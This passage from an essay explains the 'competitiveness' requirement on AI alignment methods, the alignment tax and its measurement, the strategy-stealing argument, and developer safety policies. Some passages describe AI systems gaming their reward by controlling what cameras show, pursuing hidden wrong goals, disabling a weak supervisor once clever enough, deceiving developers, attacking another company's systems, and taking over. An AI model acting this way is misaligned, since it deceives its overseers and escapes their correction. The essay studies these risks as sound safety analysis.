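# The competitiveness requirement on aligned training methods

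## What the requirement says and how the extra cost is counted

Some AI safety researchers apply a competitiveness requirement to any method for training trustworthy artificial intelligence. The method should cost little more than the ordinary way of building a comparable system, and the finished system should be about as capable. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of language models from human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the requirement its best-known form in essays and talks from 2016 onwards. He argued that developers may pass over a method that costs too much. The requirement has influenced which proposals he and others pursue or drop. It also raises a question for ideal-agent theory, the mathematical study of perfectly rational agents, because those agents are usually assumed to have unlimited or only loosely limited computation.

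"Alignment" has a narrow meaning in this work. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Suppose an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. The AI is mistaken but still aligned, and better information would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. A system can therefore be slow, ignorant or very expensive and still satisfy the definition, so anyone who also wants it to be useful has to require that separately.

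Without the second demand, the problem is trivial. Christiano remarked in 2017 that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI system, since one could build a spreadsheet instead. TheVital question is how much one gives up by doing so. Hubinger (2020) makes the same point in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* with a "do nothing" proposal, which carries no risk of causing a catastrophe but leaves the world exactly where it would have been anyway. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) observes that people could avoid a takeover by superintelligent machines by never building one, or by locking one in a secure box and never interacting with it. He counts the problem as solved only if people also get the main benefits of superintelligent AI, and get some of them from the dangerous kind of system itself. This standard differs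 from Christiano's because the main benefits could in principle arrive late and at great expense, whereas Christiano asks for rough parity with whatever a less careful developer could build.

### The benchmark and its aligned counterpart

Researchers compare an aligned training method against an *unaligned benchmark*, which is a concrete training method that takes no special care for alignment. A method is *competitive* when its cost and the capability it yields are close to those of the best unaligned method available.

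In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January 2017, Christiano compares a "benchmark AI", built from certain ingredients, with its "aligned analog", which has question marks where the method should go. The analog has to be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and it has to stay so as the ingredients improve. A later slide illustrates the last condition with the beginning of a computer program. The first line imports reinforcement learning (training by reward) from a library of capabilities, and the next starts to define a "hopefully aligned agent". Improving the imported algorithm should therefore improve the aligned agent too. Christiano also notes that each possible AI poses a different problem, so a solution for one benchmark may not work for another.

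In March 2018 Christiano described one of the benchmarks he kept in mind, a system with three parts that are trained together. The first is a pair of networks, one that chooses actions and one that judges positions. They are trained the way DeepMind trained its game-playing program AlphaZero. The system searches ahead for good moves, then trains the networks to predict what the search will find. The second part is a model that predicts what the system will observe after each action. The third is a reward function, learned from the scores people give to sequences of actions and predicted observations. Christiano thought that with very powerful networks, such a system could plausibly outcompete humans decisively. He also thought it was unsafe, because it searches for sequences that look good to people, and controlling what the cameras show may be easier than improving the world. He was also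 concerned that many different networks could score well in training while pursuing the wrong goals, which would only become apparent in new situations.

A description this detailed lets a researcher say exactly how the system would cause trouble, and it gives a figure for the safer variant to come close to. A description of "AI in general" would be too vague for either purpose.

It is hard to compare two systems that have different goals. Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, an earlier essay by Christiano with the same title as the slides, defines the goal as narrowing the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values. But human values might be harder to realise than some cruder aim, so a gap could remain even if the training method were perfect. Christiano therefore compares the systems on intermediate goals that are useful for almost any final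 aim, such as keeping oneself secure or acquiring income. An aligned system counts as equally competitive if it is about as good at achieving these goals for its operator as an unaligned system is at achieving them for itself. This seems reasonable, but it means that the requirement covers general competence and leaves out any difficulty specific to doing good.

### The criterion of 2017

In February 2017 Christiano named three properties he wanted in an alignment method. A *secure* method works even in the least convenient circumstances, as if an adversary had chosen them, and the case for it rests on argument and analysis as well as observation. A *competitive* method produces AI as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means. A *scalable* method works just as well when the underlying learning algorithms become much more powerful.

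He then explained the second of these. An ideal competitive method requires no additional engineering for each domain, so developers who have aligned a system for medicine do not have to start again for law. It needs little more data or computation than the benchmark, and it does not force developers to use or avoid particular techniques. For example, a method that works only for systems without reinforcement learning would not be competitive if reinforcement learning turned out to be the best way to build capable systems, even if the method met the other conditions.

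Scalability also affects the cost, because a method that stops working whenever learning algorithms improve needs new research each time, and that research costs money.

Read literally, "as efficient as the best" allows no extra cost whatever. Christiano's actual test of success is looser. He would count a strategy as a success if its additional costs are *sublinear*: the fraction of resources that goes to alignment research and to overhead in running the system should fall as AI systems become more powerful, and should converge to zero. Let C be what a project costs without alignment, and let A(C) be what alignment adds to a project of that size. If more powerful systems are also the more expensive ones, the test is

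A(C) / C → 0 as C → ∞.

(Christiano's fraction is strictly A(C) / (C + A(C)), the share of the whole bill. It goes to zero exactly when the simpler ratio does.)

Two invented methods show how the test works. The first adds A(C) = 10√C, so its share is 10/√C. The second adds a tenth of C, so A(C) = 0.1C. A and C can be measured in dollars, hours of computing or any other unit, as long as both use the same one.

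| Ordinary cost C | First method adds 10√C | Share | Second method adds 0.1C | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 10% |

Only the first method meets the requirement. But a developer with a project of size 100 would be much better off with the second, which adds 10% to the cost, while the first doubles it. The two methods cost the same at size 10,000, and the first is cheaper only above that size.

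The limit means that, for any share a developer will accept, the method's extra cost stays below that share once the project is large enough. With an extra cost of 10√C, the share drops below 5% once C exceeds 40,000, and below 0.1% once C exceeds 100 million. The limit does not determine how large the project must be. With 1,000√C, the method still passes, but it doubles the cost of a project of size 1,000,000, and its share does not fall to 1% until C reaches 10 billion. If nobody builds projects that large, the good behaviour in the limit has no practical value. The extra cost itself also keeps growing as its share falls, and for the first method in the table it grows a hundredfold from top to bottom.

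The test can also be too strict. A method that always added exactly 1% would fail, since 1% never converges to zero, although most developers would be delighted to have it. Christiano's earlier essay on Arbital, *Scalable AI control*, says that either a 1% increase in the difficulty of deploying future systems or a constant amount of work for each new problem "would seem great". Only the constant amount of work passes the later test. It is probably best to use the criterion to distinguish methods that improve with scale from methods that get worse, and to judge whether an overhead is acceptable by its actual size. ARC's researchers have stayed relaxed about that size. One at ARC in 2026 still described the hoped-for result as an aligned system at "a manageable alignment tax", and the organisation's work on explaining networks allows an overhead as large as training itself, or 100%.

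Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, has put the sublinear test into a form that one can measure. Canale defines the burden of alignment as the amount of some stated resource that a given method needs to bring a model from a given starting point to a fixed safety target, meaning a particular evaluation and a tolerated rate of failures on it. This removes some of the vagueness in "aligned", which Christiano himself called extremely imprecise, at the price of depending on how good the evaluation is. The hypothesis is that burden follows a power law,

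B(N) = a·N^α,

where N stands for the model's capability, for instance its number of adjustable parameters. Against a budget proportional to N, the share is a·N^(α−1). It vanishes if α is below 1, stays constant if α equals 1, and grows without bound if α is above 1. The first invented method above is the case a = 10, α = ½. Canale's first measurements gave exponents of 0.60 for resistance to adversarial attack, −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for stated dispositions, while two other risks gave no clear answer.

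Two of Canale's results change how one should read the limit. The first is that if the budget grows as N^β instead of N, the threshold for α moves from 1 to β. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so total computation grows roughly as the square of the parameter count. If the extra computation for alignment grew as N^1.5, it would grow faster than the parameter count but still shrink as a share of total computation. The same method can therefore pass or fail depending on which of these its overhead is compared with, and a claim of sublinear overhead is not very informative unless its author specifies the comparison.

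The second result concerns sums of costs. Alignment involves several jobs, each with its own cost, and in the long run the fastest-growing cost decides the outcome. Suppose a method costs 10√C for one job and 0.01C for another. At C = 100, the second job accounts for 1 unit out of 101, and a curve fitted to projects of that size would look almost exactly like a square root. At C = 1,000,000, the two jobs cost 10,000 each, and together they are 2% of C. As C grows further, this share falls towards 1% but no lower, so the method fails the test. That would have been hard to see from the small projects. Canale proves more generally that when the burden is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients, fits to small models underestimate the exponent that governs large ones. This is a problem for a criterion that concerns a limit, because all the available evidence comes from systems smaller than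 the ones people worry about.

### Capability, money and time

So far A has been a single number. In practice, an aligned system may perform worse, cost more or arrive later than its rival, and these differences can only be added together if they are converted to a common unit.

The extra cost, delay or lost capability of an aligned system, compared with its unaligned benchmark, is commonly called the *alignment tax*. Wiktionary's entry for the term traces it to a talk that Christiano gave in August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In an introduction to the term, markovial and Dakara point out that the word "tax" misleadingly suggests money. Developer time, computation and lost performance all count. They explain that with no tax, aligning a system loses nothing, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned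 one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system loses all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit at all. They expect reality to fall somewhere in between.

*Aligning adds time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) estimates how much longer a careful project takes than a reckless one. It imagines two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky proposes that in the ordinary case the careful project will need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He argues mostly by analogy with other engineering, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that was almost free of errors but cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. If the reckless project takes two years, the minimum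 delay is one year, or half the project's length. If it takes ten years, the minimum is two years, or a fifth. The minimum delay therefore grows sublinearly with project length, since it stays at two years for any reckless project longer than four years, but Yudkowsky gives no upper limit on the actual delay.

Three later writers classified the extra cost more systematically. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), published by the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes *performance*, *cost* and *date* competitiveness. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems, cost-competitive to the extent that it is no more expensive to build or operate, and date-competitive to the extent that developers can create it as soon as its competitors or not much later. Kokotajlo had noticed that people on the AI Alignment Forum,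 a website for technical discussion, usually meant performance when they called a system competitive, but sometimes meant cost and sometimes both.

Which of the three matters depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagined a world in which the first system to pass some threshold improves so fast that its owners gain control of everything. A project there could be building a system twice as capable as its rival's at half the price and still lose because it needs 100 days longer. In a world where AI systems spread slowly through the economy over several decades, the same 100 days would hardly matter, and the better, cheaper design would win. He also rated some proposals on all three measures, though he called his ratings "hot takes". He thought that training state-of-the-art systems to have human values would do well on performance and fairly well on cost, but would be slow because it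 is hard to get right. He thought iterated amplification, Christiano's plan for building up a powerful system from imitations of humans, would be reasonably quick but weaker on performance and cost.

Two months later Hubinger proposed dividing competitiveness into two kinds. A method has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing the whole lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system would do what people want advanced AI to do, such as filling particular economic roles. Both tests are more lenient than Christiano's. A team with a two-year lead could spend eighteen months of it on alignment and pass the first test, even though the method had made the project much longer. A system could pass the second by filling most of the roles people care about while being much less capable than the best rival. In the stricter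 usage, which compares a method with an unaligned benchmark, training competitiveness means that the process is about as efficient as rival processes, and performance competitiveness means that the product is about as capable as rival products.

The third scheme, from Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), draws on his experience running alignment work at OpenAI. His team there turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. He separates *performance taxes* (the aligned model does worse at something), *development taxes* (researchers' time, computation, and payments to the people who rate outputs) and *time-to-deployment taxes* (the wall-clock time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one aligned well enough to release). He estimated that developing InstructGPT took roughly 5–20% of the resources used to develop GPT-3, and that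 its time-to-deployment tax was about nine months.

The most useful part of Leike's essay is its method for expressing a loss in performance as extra computation. A three-point drop on a test means little to a buyer, so Leike asks how much more computation the aligned model must use, when it answers, to match the unaligned model's score. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computation is to generate several answers and keep the best. If the model always has to generate two answers instead of one, it uses twice the computation and the tax is 100%. Leike's second example is a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, which he calls a 40% tax. The correct figure is 30%, because the model needs only one answer on the other nine-tenths, so it averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task.

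This method converts lost capability into money, which can then be added to the other costs in A(C). The conversion works only where more computation restores the capability. If the aligned model cannot do the task however many times it tries, T has no finite value and A(C) does not include the loss.

Whether a tax is tolerable also depends on the cost it is a percentage of. Leike considers using AI systems to do alignment research, and supposes that, before any tax, this work would cost 1% of what it costs to develop the next model. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which might well be tolerable even though the tax sounds prohibitive. For a product sold to customers who can easily switch, he thinks even a 10% tax could be too much.

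The three schemes fit together as follows.

| What one asks | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is the finished system? | performance | performance competitiveness | performance tax |
| What does it cost to build? | cost | training competitiveness | development tax |
| What does it cost to run? | cost | no separate heading | performance tax, when counted as extra computation |
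| How much later does it arrive? | date | training competitiveness, as loss of a lead | time-to-deployment tax |

The rows do not match perfectly. Kokotajlo's date covers the whole wait for a system, including the years researchers might need to invent the method, while Leike starts the clock when the pretrained model is ready. Leike would count the invention of a method that works indefinitely as a one-time development cost, and he argues against counting it toward the cost of today's models, which do not need such a method. A one-time cost does best on the sublinear test, because its share of a project's cost falls in inverse proportion to the project's size. Leike thought most of InstructGPT's development cost was nearly of this kind, since aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. He added that in practice companies spend more on aligning their bigger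 models because more is at stake.

A larger mismatch concerns the baseline. Machine-learning papers tend to keep only the first row of the table and to compare a model with itself before safety training. A typical paper, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), defines the tax as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score on the same tests afterwards. This is easy to compute but leaves out the price of the safety training and the time it took. It also allows negative taxes, and Leike reports some. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, because raw models are not trained to be helpful and are awkward to use. But Christiano compares an aligned AI with the best AI that one could build by any means. A competitor who did not care about alignment would probably train the raw model further for whatever customers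 like, and skip only the parts of the work that cost more than they earn. An aligned model can easily beat its own starting point and still trail that competitor's model, so a negative tax relative to the starting point does not show that a method is competitive in Christiano's sense.

Microscope AI, one of Hubinger's eleven proposals, shows how a method can pass one test and fail another. He takes the idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Researchers train a network only to predict some body of data, and during training they use interpretability tools to check that it is not pursuing any objective of its own. They never let it act. They use the same tools to extract what it has learned about the data, and people then use that knowledge to make decisions.

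Microscope AI looks competitive to train. Developers already knew in 2020 how to train powerful predictors such as GPT-2, and the method uses much the same process and adds inspection. Hubinger's main doubt about training was how much effort it would take to extract what the network knows. He called performance perhaps the biggest question mark over the proposal. A human has to stand between the network and every action. For a few weighty decisions, such as those of a chief executive, the human's salary hardly matters and better understanding might be all one needs. The method is no use for fine motor control, and it costs too much for millions of small decisions a day because each one needs a person. In Kokotajlo's terms, motor control would be a failure of performance and the small decisions a failure on the cost of operation. In Leike's terms, the method has a performance tax with no finite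 T, since the missing ability is the ability to act, and no further computation by a network that only predicts will supply it.

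## Why a method that costs too much might not be used

In February 2017 Christiano gave two arguments for requiring an alignment method to be competitive. He predicted that developers would find it hard to use a costly method while their rivals did without one. He also argued that researchers can easily deceive themselves about how costly a method will turn out to be. Neither argument depends on the other. A world government with a monopoly on AI would have no rivals, but its researchers could still misjudge how costly their methods would be.

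### The adoption argument

Suppose the only known way to keep an advanced AI system under control makes it half as efficient. Every developer then has to choose between efficiency and control. Christiano expected the most efficient systems to come from whoever accepted the largest risk of catastrophe, or perhaps from people who wanted unaligned AI. A careful developer cannot prevent this by adopting the safer method unless the others adopt it too, because it would fall behind them.

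Christiano thought such coordination was possible. Governments could require developers to invest enough in alignment, or restrict the kinds of AI that anyone may deploy. But he thought such rules were already difficult to enforce within one country and would be harder to enforce between countries, since a less prudent competitor might overtake any country that held back its own industry. He also expected that society would eventually be able and willing to pay something for control. His claim is that coordination gets harder as the cost of alignment rises, so alignment researchers can make it easier by lowering that cost.

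Getting every developer to accept the extra cost of a training method becomes much harder as that cost rises. Suppose ten developers decide independently. If each accepts with probability 99%, all ten accept with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. If a higher cost lowers the individual probability to 90%, the joint probability falls to 35%, and at 50% it is about one in a thousand. Real developers do not decide independently, since a law can bind all of them at once and a single defection can give the rest an excuse. Even so, when the outcome depends on the least careful developer, mild reluctance in each one adds up to a serious obstacle.

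### The epistemic argument

Christiano also argues that researchers can usually tell when a method is roughly competitive, but can hardly tell how far an uncompetitive method falls short. His example is a method that rules out some technique. Such a method is clearly not competitive in general, but nobody can say how far avoiding the technique will set developers back, because that depends on future AI research. In 2017, for instance, a researcher might have proposed doing without reinforcement learning and guessed that developers would lose little, but by 2026 the leading developers relied on it heavily.

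A researcher in this position is likely to be too optimistic and decide that the loss in competitiveness will probably be acceptable. Under the stricter standard, the researcher has to repair or drop the method, without needing to guess how large the loss will be. Christiano gave a related reason for preferring methods that work with many different techniques. If a method works in every situation researchers can foresee, that is a good sign it will also work in unforeseen ones.

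The argument is more useful for guiding research than for predicting what developers will do. Not knowing a method's cost is different from knowing that the cost is high, and a developer with two finished systems can compare them. The first half of the argument also looks weaker than it did in 2017. Canale's result on sums of costs means that a method can look clearly sublinear in every project small enough to test and still fail in larger ones, so rough competitiveness may not be easy to recognise.

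Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected to all three properties Christiano had asked for: security, competitiveness and scalability. He found them very difficult to satisfy and doubted that a good outcome strictly required them. Christiano wanted to aim for something known to be sufficient, and to relax the requirements only after finding a fundamental obstacle. Shah replied that if the requirements are impossible to meet, researchers may struggle to find that out. They might spend years trying to make a system provably robust when no such proof is possible, even though any system they trained would in practice be robust enough never to fail catastrophically. They would neither succeed nor discover an obstacle, and most of their work would be useless. He suspected that only conceptual thinking could reveal such an obstacle. He was pessimistic about conceptual thinking, but less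 confident in that pessimism because such thinking had been very important in a few cases.

Christiano's essay already contained a partial answer. He accepted that the requirements might be infeasible and said that the first task would then be to understand clearly why. Knowing this would help researchers choose less ambitious goals and help everyone else prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution. He also preferred that people openly disagree with the strong requirements rather than quietly accept milder ones. But this answer depends on a failed search producing an understanding of the obstacle, which Shah doubted would happen.

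Shah's objection seems weaker against competitiveness than against security. A research programme that aims for zero overhead but only cuts it from 100% to 10% has still made coordination much easier, whereas one that never reaches a proof of robustness may have achieved little. The objection still applies near the end of a competitiveness programme, when researchers might spend years removing a last 5% of overhead that every developer would have accepted.

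### Why matching rivals might be enough

The adoption argument is most worrying if one reckless developer can ruin the outcome for everybody. Whether one can depends on what an unaligned system can achieve when most other systems are aligned. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the assumption that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much. The influence people gain has to be flexible, so that they can decide later what to do with it. The name comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that one player can do at least as well as another by adopting the other's strategy.

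Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people's resources can be divided into 99 parts, each as large as the AI's. If every part gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each ends up with about 1% of the total, and people keep 99%. To keep that share, people need AI systems that are as good at gaining influence for them as the unaligned AI is at gaining it for itself. This is Christiano's requirement of rough parity, and meeting it does not involve preventing the unaligned AI from existing.

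Some invented numbers show what happens if the parity is imperfect. Suppose that aligning their systems takes half of people's resources, once. The ratio of their resources to the unaligned AI's falls from 99:1 to 49.5:1, and people still hold 98% of the total. Now suppose that they lose nothing at the start, but the AI's resources grow 10% a year faster than theirs. The AI catches up in about 48 years. If its advantage is 1% a year, it needs about 460. So people can survive a large one-time loss more easily than a small but permanent disadvantage in growth. This justifies the sublinear test better than a developer's budget does, because an overhead whose share falls towards zero stops slowing its owner's growth.

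The assumption has several exceptions, some of which Christiano discussed with the computer engineer Wei Dai. An unaligned AI may care more about the distant future than people do, and so invest more. Christiano thought this would give it a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai answered that if people would, on reflection, want to give the long term much more weight than they do now, even a one-time advantage could deprive them of much of the future's potential value. Christiano added that some people may never try to use aligned AI, or may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time.

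Dai mainly objected that people make mistakes. An AI that defers to its user's short-term wishes will act on those mistakes, while an unaligned rival can plan without them and exploit them. A user may also be unable to copy a complicated strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano replied that the wishes he had in mind were more like an instruction to make money and keep the user in control of it than "start a car company". The AI would interpret "control" as the user would on reflection, and it would learn the value of different resources from an even smarter AI. He agreed that an AI which only learned its user's narrow everyday goals would probably not be both aligned and competitive enough for the argument to apply. His defence therefore depends on a training method that can pass on the judgement of a system smarter than any human supervisor, and researchers would still have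 to make it work at low cost.

People also need food, breathable air and freedom from disease, while machines do not. In a war that killed most people and spared most computers, an unaligned AI could gain relative to people by a strategy that no human group would want to copy. Comparing shares also leaves out such losses, because shares measure only how the remaining resources are divided. In these cases equal capability is not enough, and people would need either a lead or some way to prevent the conflict.

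### Which costs matter in which competition

Kokotajlo proposed his three kinds of competitiveness partly to think about this problem. He sketched three possible futures as illustrations, without claiming they were the most likely, and considered which kind of competitiveness would be decisive in each.

In the scenario Kokotajlo called "FOOM", the first system past some threshold wins everything. A project may still win despite weaknesses in performance and cost, but a short delay can make it lose. Kokotajlo thought iterated amplification would perform well enough because it could reach the level at which rapid improvement begins. It would cost more than its rivals, but the first project close to that level could probably attract a lot of money, for instance through nationalisation, and spend some of it on alignment. A project that planned to overtake its rivals with a better design would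 still lose if it finished after them.

In the slower "Gradual Economic Takeover", billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy, but no person, group or machine holds most of the power. The values of the most popular designs shape the future, so designs compete mainly on cost and performance. Kokotajlo thought that training state-of-the-art systems to have human values would suit this future, since it would do little harm that the approach is slow.

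The "Final Conflict" has the same kind of economy, but several factions spend almost a decade scheming against each other, mostly through propaganda, shifting alliances and cold warfare. A far-sighted faction can beat a richer one that is badly run, so factions need the most capable AI advisers they can get and hardly care what they cost. Kokotajlo's example of a method that would fail here is impact regularisation, which modifies an AI so that it deliberately avoids having a large effect on the world. He thought such systems could compete in the gradual economy but would make poor advisers to world leaders, who need advice that has large effects.

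The same method can therefore be competitive in one future and useless in another, which cannot be captured by a single figure for the alignment tax. Kokotajlo also saw a more general difficulty in the scenarios. In any contest with unaligned systems, at least one of them will cut ethical corners that aligned systems will not, which gives it an advantage. The advantage may be small, but if the contest has no deadline, small differences in cost and performance have time to outweigh luck, as in the growth-rate calculation above. If the deadline is too close, nobody has time to align anything. He suggested that one should perhaps hope for a moderate race between these extremes.

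### How much developers would accept

In a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, on 11 December 2022, Christiano forecast that AI developers would put 5–50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1–5%. A share s of total investment adds s/(1 − s) to the cost of everything else, so Christiano's range corresponds to an extra cost of about 5% to 100%, and Alfour's to about 1% to 5%. If a method doubled the cost of a project, the extra cost would be at the top of Christiano's range and about twenty times the top of Alfour's.

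Alfour and Christiano disagreed less about developers' concern than these figures suggest. Alfour gave a low estimate because he thought funders struggle to recognise useful alignment work. He added that outsiders can hardly distinguish it from spending meant to save a company's reputation after a small accident. Christiano suspected that Alfour would look at the same budget and say much of it was not really alignment. A high figure for investment is therefore weak evidence that developers would pay for the particular method that works.

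Christiano expected a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical case that seemed really bad to him. Anything longer would be hard for institutional, political and social reasons. He thought that two kinds of evidence would persuade the major developers. Tests would have to show that an AI takeover had a real chance of success, and experiments with deliberately weak supervisors would have to show AI systems behaving well until they were clever enough to disable the supervisor, then disabling it without any earlier failed attempts.

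Alfour doubted that a laboratory demonstration would be enough. He thought people would dismiss it because the system already in use seemed harmless, while a dangerous system in the real world would wait until it was likely to succeed. Christiano also worried that people might believe the demonstration but find the problem hard to fix or the risk hard to estimate, and so delay only a little. He also worried that an AI might deceive its developers without any such warning from the laboratory.

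OpenAI faced a milder version of this choice in the summer of 2026. One of its models had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the model activity being monitored.

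A developer will evidently accept some overhead and delay that its competitors have not agreed to share. The 20% applies only to monitored activity, so it can't be compared directly with forecasts about total investment. Still, a company accepted an overhead that may well stay proportional to use, in which case it would fail the sublinear test. The two-week pause was much shorter than the delays Christiano had predicted, although an open-ended hold on the largest run could come closer to them. OpenAI also acted after a real attack, when the danger was easier to see than it would be in the subtle cases.

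### Paying the cost together

Governments can try to impose the alignment tax on everyone instead of lowering it. If a rule forbids the cheapest dangerous methods and everyone obeys it, an aligned system only has to match the best system that the rule allows, rather than the best that anyone could build. A method that doubles the cost of training can then succeed, as long as governments enforce the rule.

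Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the most drastic form of this kind of rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans until researchers can build it safely, which may take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

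The agreement would forbid any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low, about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. To check compliance, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. It would forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The coalition would also restrict some research, because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous.

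Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up America's lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it does not exist. Their estimates for partial pauses support the adoption argument, since a pause gains little time unless nearly everyone joins. Christiano concluded from this argument that research should reduce the need for coordination, whereas Scher and colleagues conclude that coordination is the only acceptable course, because they think the alignment problem is too hard to solve in time.

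In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano gave a more pessimistic estimate of feasible delay. He gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he meant that nobody can use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. If that happened, he expected efforts at delay to gain months or years, not decades. He thought delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very challenging even after dramatic evidence of severe risk, and less likely than not to happen.

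He also doubted that people would use the extra time well. Immediate threats would take up much of their attention. AI systems would speed up some of the work, but people might not be able to check and understand the systems' ideas quickly enough to rely on them. He therefore wanted researchers to look for new methods in advance. A delay gives them more time to find a competitive method, but they still need one unless the delay can last indefinitely.

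Christiano's estimates imply a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle scale to superhuman AI. Even if they can, he thought it fairly likely that a takeover would happen because developers had not applied them well enough. He believed developers could push these methods much harder than they do. In such a takeover, developers would have had methods that could work but not put enough into them, so their willingness to do so would matter as much as any new research.

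### What developers say about careless rivals

The largest developers have written expectations about competitors into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards the company expects to need against severe harm and how it will confirm that they are sufficient. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only after rigorously confirming that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

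Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. The clause's third condition is weaker than it may sound. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second system with similar abilities may add little to the total risk, because anyone who wants to misuse such a system already can. The rival's carelessness could make the condition easier for OpenAI to meet, and a third developer could then reason the same way about both.

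OpenAI has kept its Preparedness Framework while adding to it. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and still described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August, after the Hugging Face incident, the company said it would develop the framework further to cover training as well as deployment.

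Anthropic went further by making its promises depend on what others do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this version with a substantially new one in February 2026, and its policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4, from July, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

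Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes essentially the adoption argument. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had not yet faced this situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it now separates the measures it expects to take whatever its competitors do from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. It would prefer outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers, under national rules similar enough to avoid a race to the bottom.

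An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
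| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

The commitment to delay while in the lead resembles Hubinger's test of training competitiveness, since Anthropic promises to use its lead for safety but does not promise to fall behind. The third commitment applies only to measures that are no more expensive for Anthropic than for the competitor that already uses them. No row covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the case Christiano's argument is about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but this is a statement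 of intent that leaves the decision open.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, less than five months after version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets the company's voluntary steps beside proposed principles for legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. A company loses sales and influence when it pauses general release, though the pause does not by itself stop training. Anthropic's decision is a direct counterexample to any claim that a leading developer will never accept a substantial cost alone. A lasting pause while competitors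 keep releasing new models would better test Christiano's weaker claim, that a cost becomes harder to bear the larger it is and the longer others avoid it.

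## What alignment training has cost in practice

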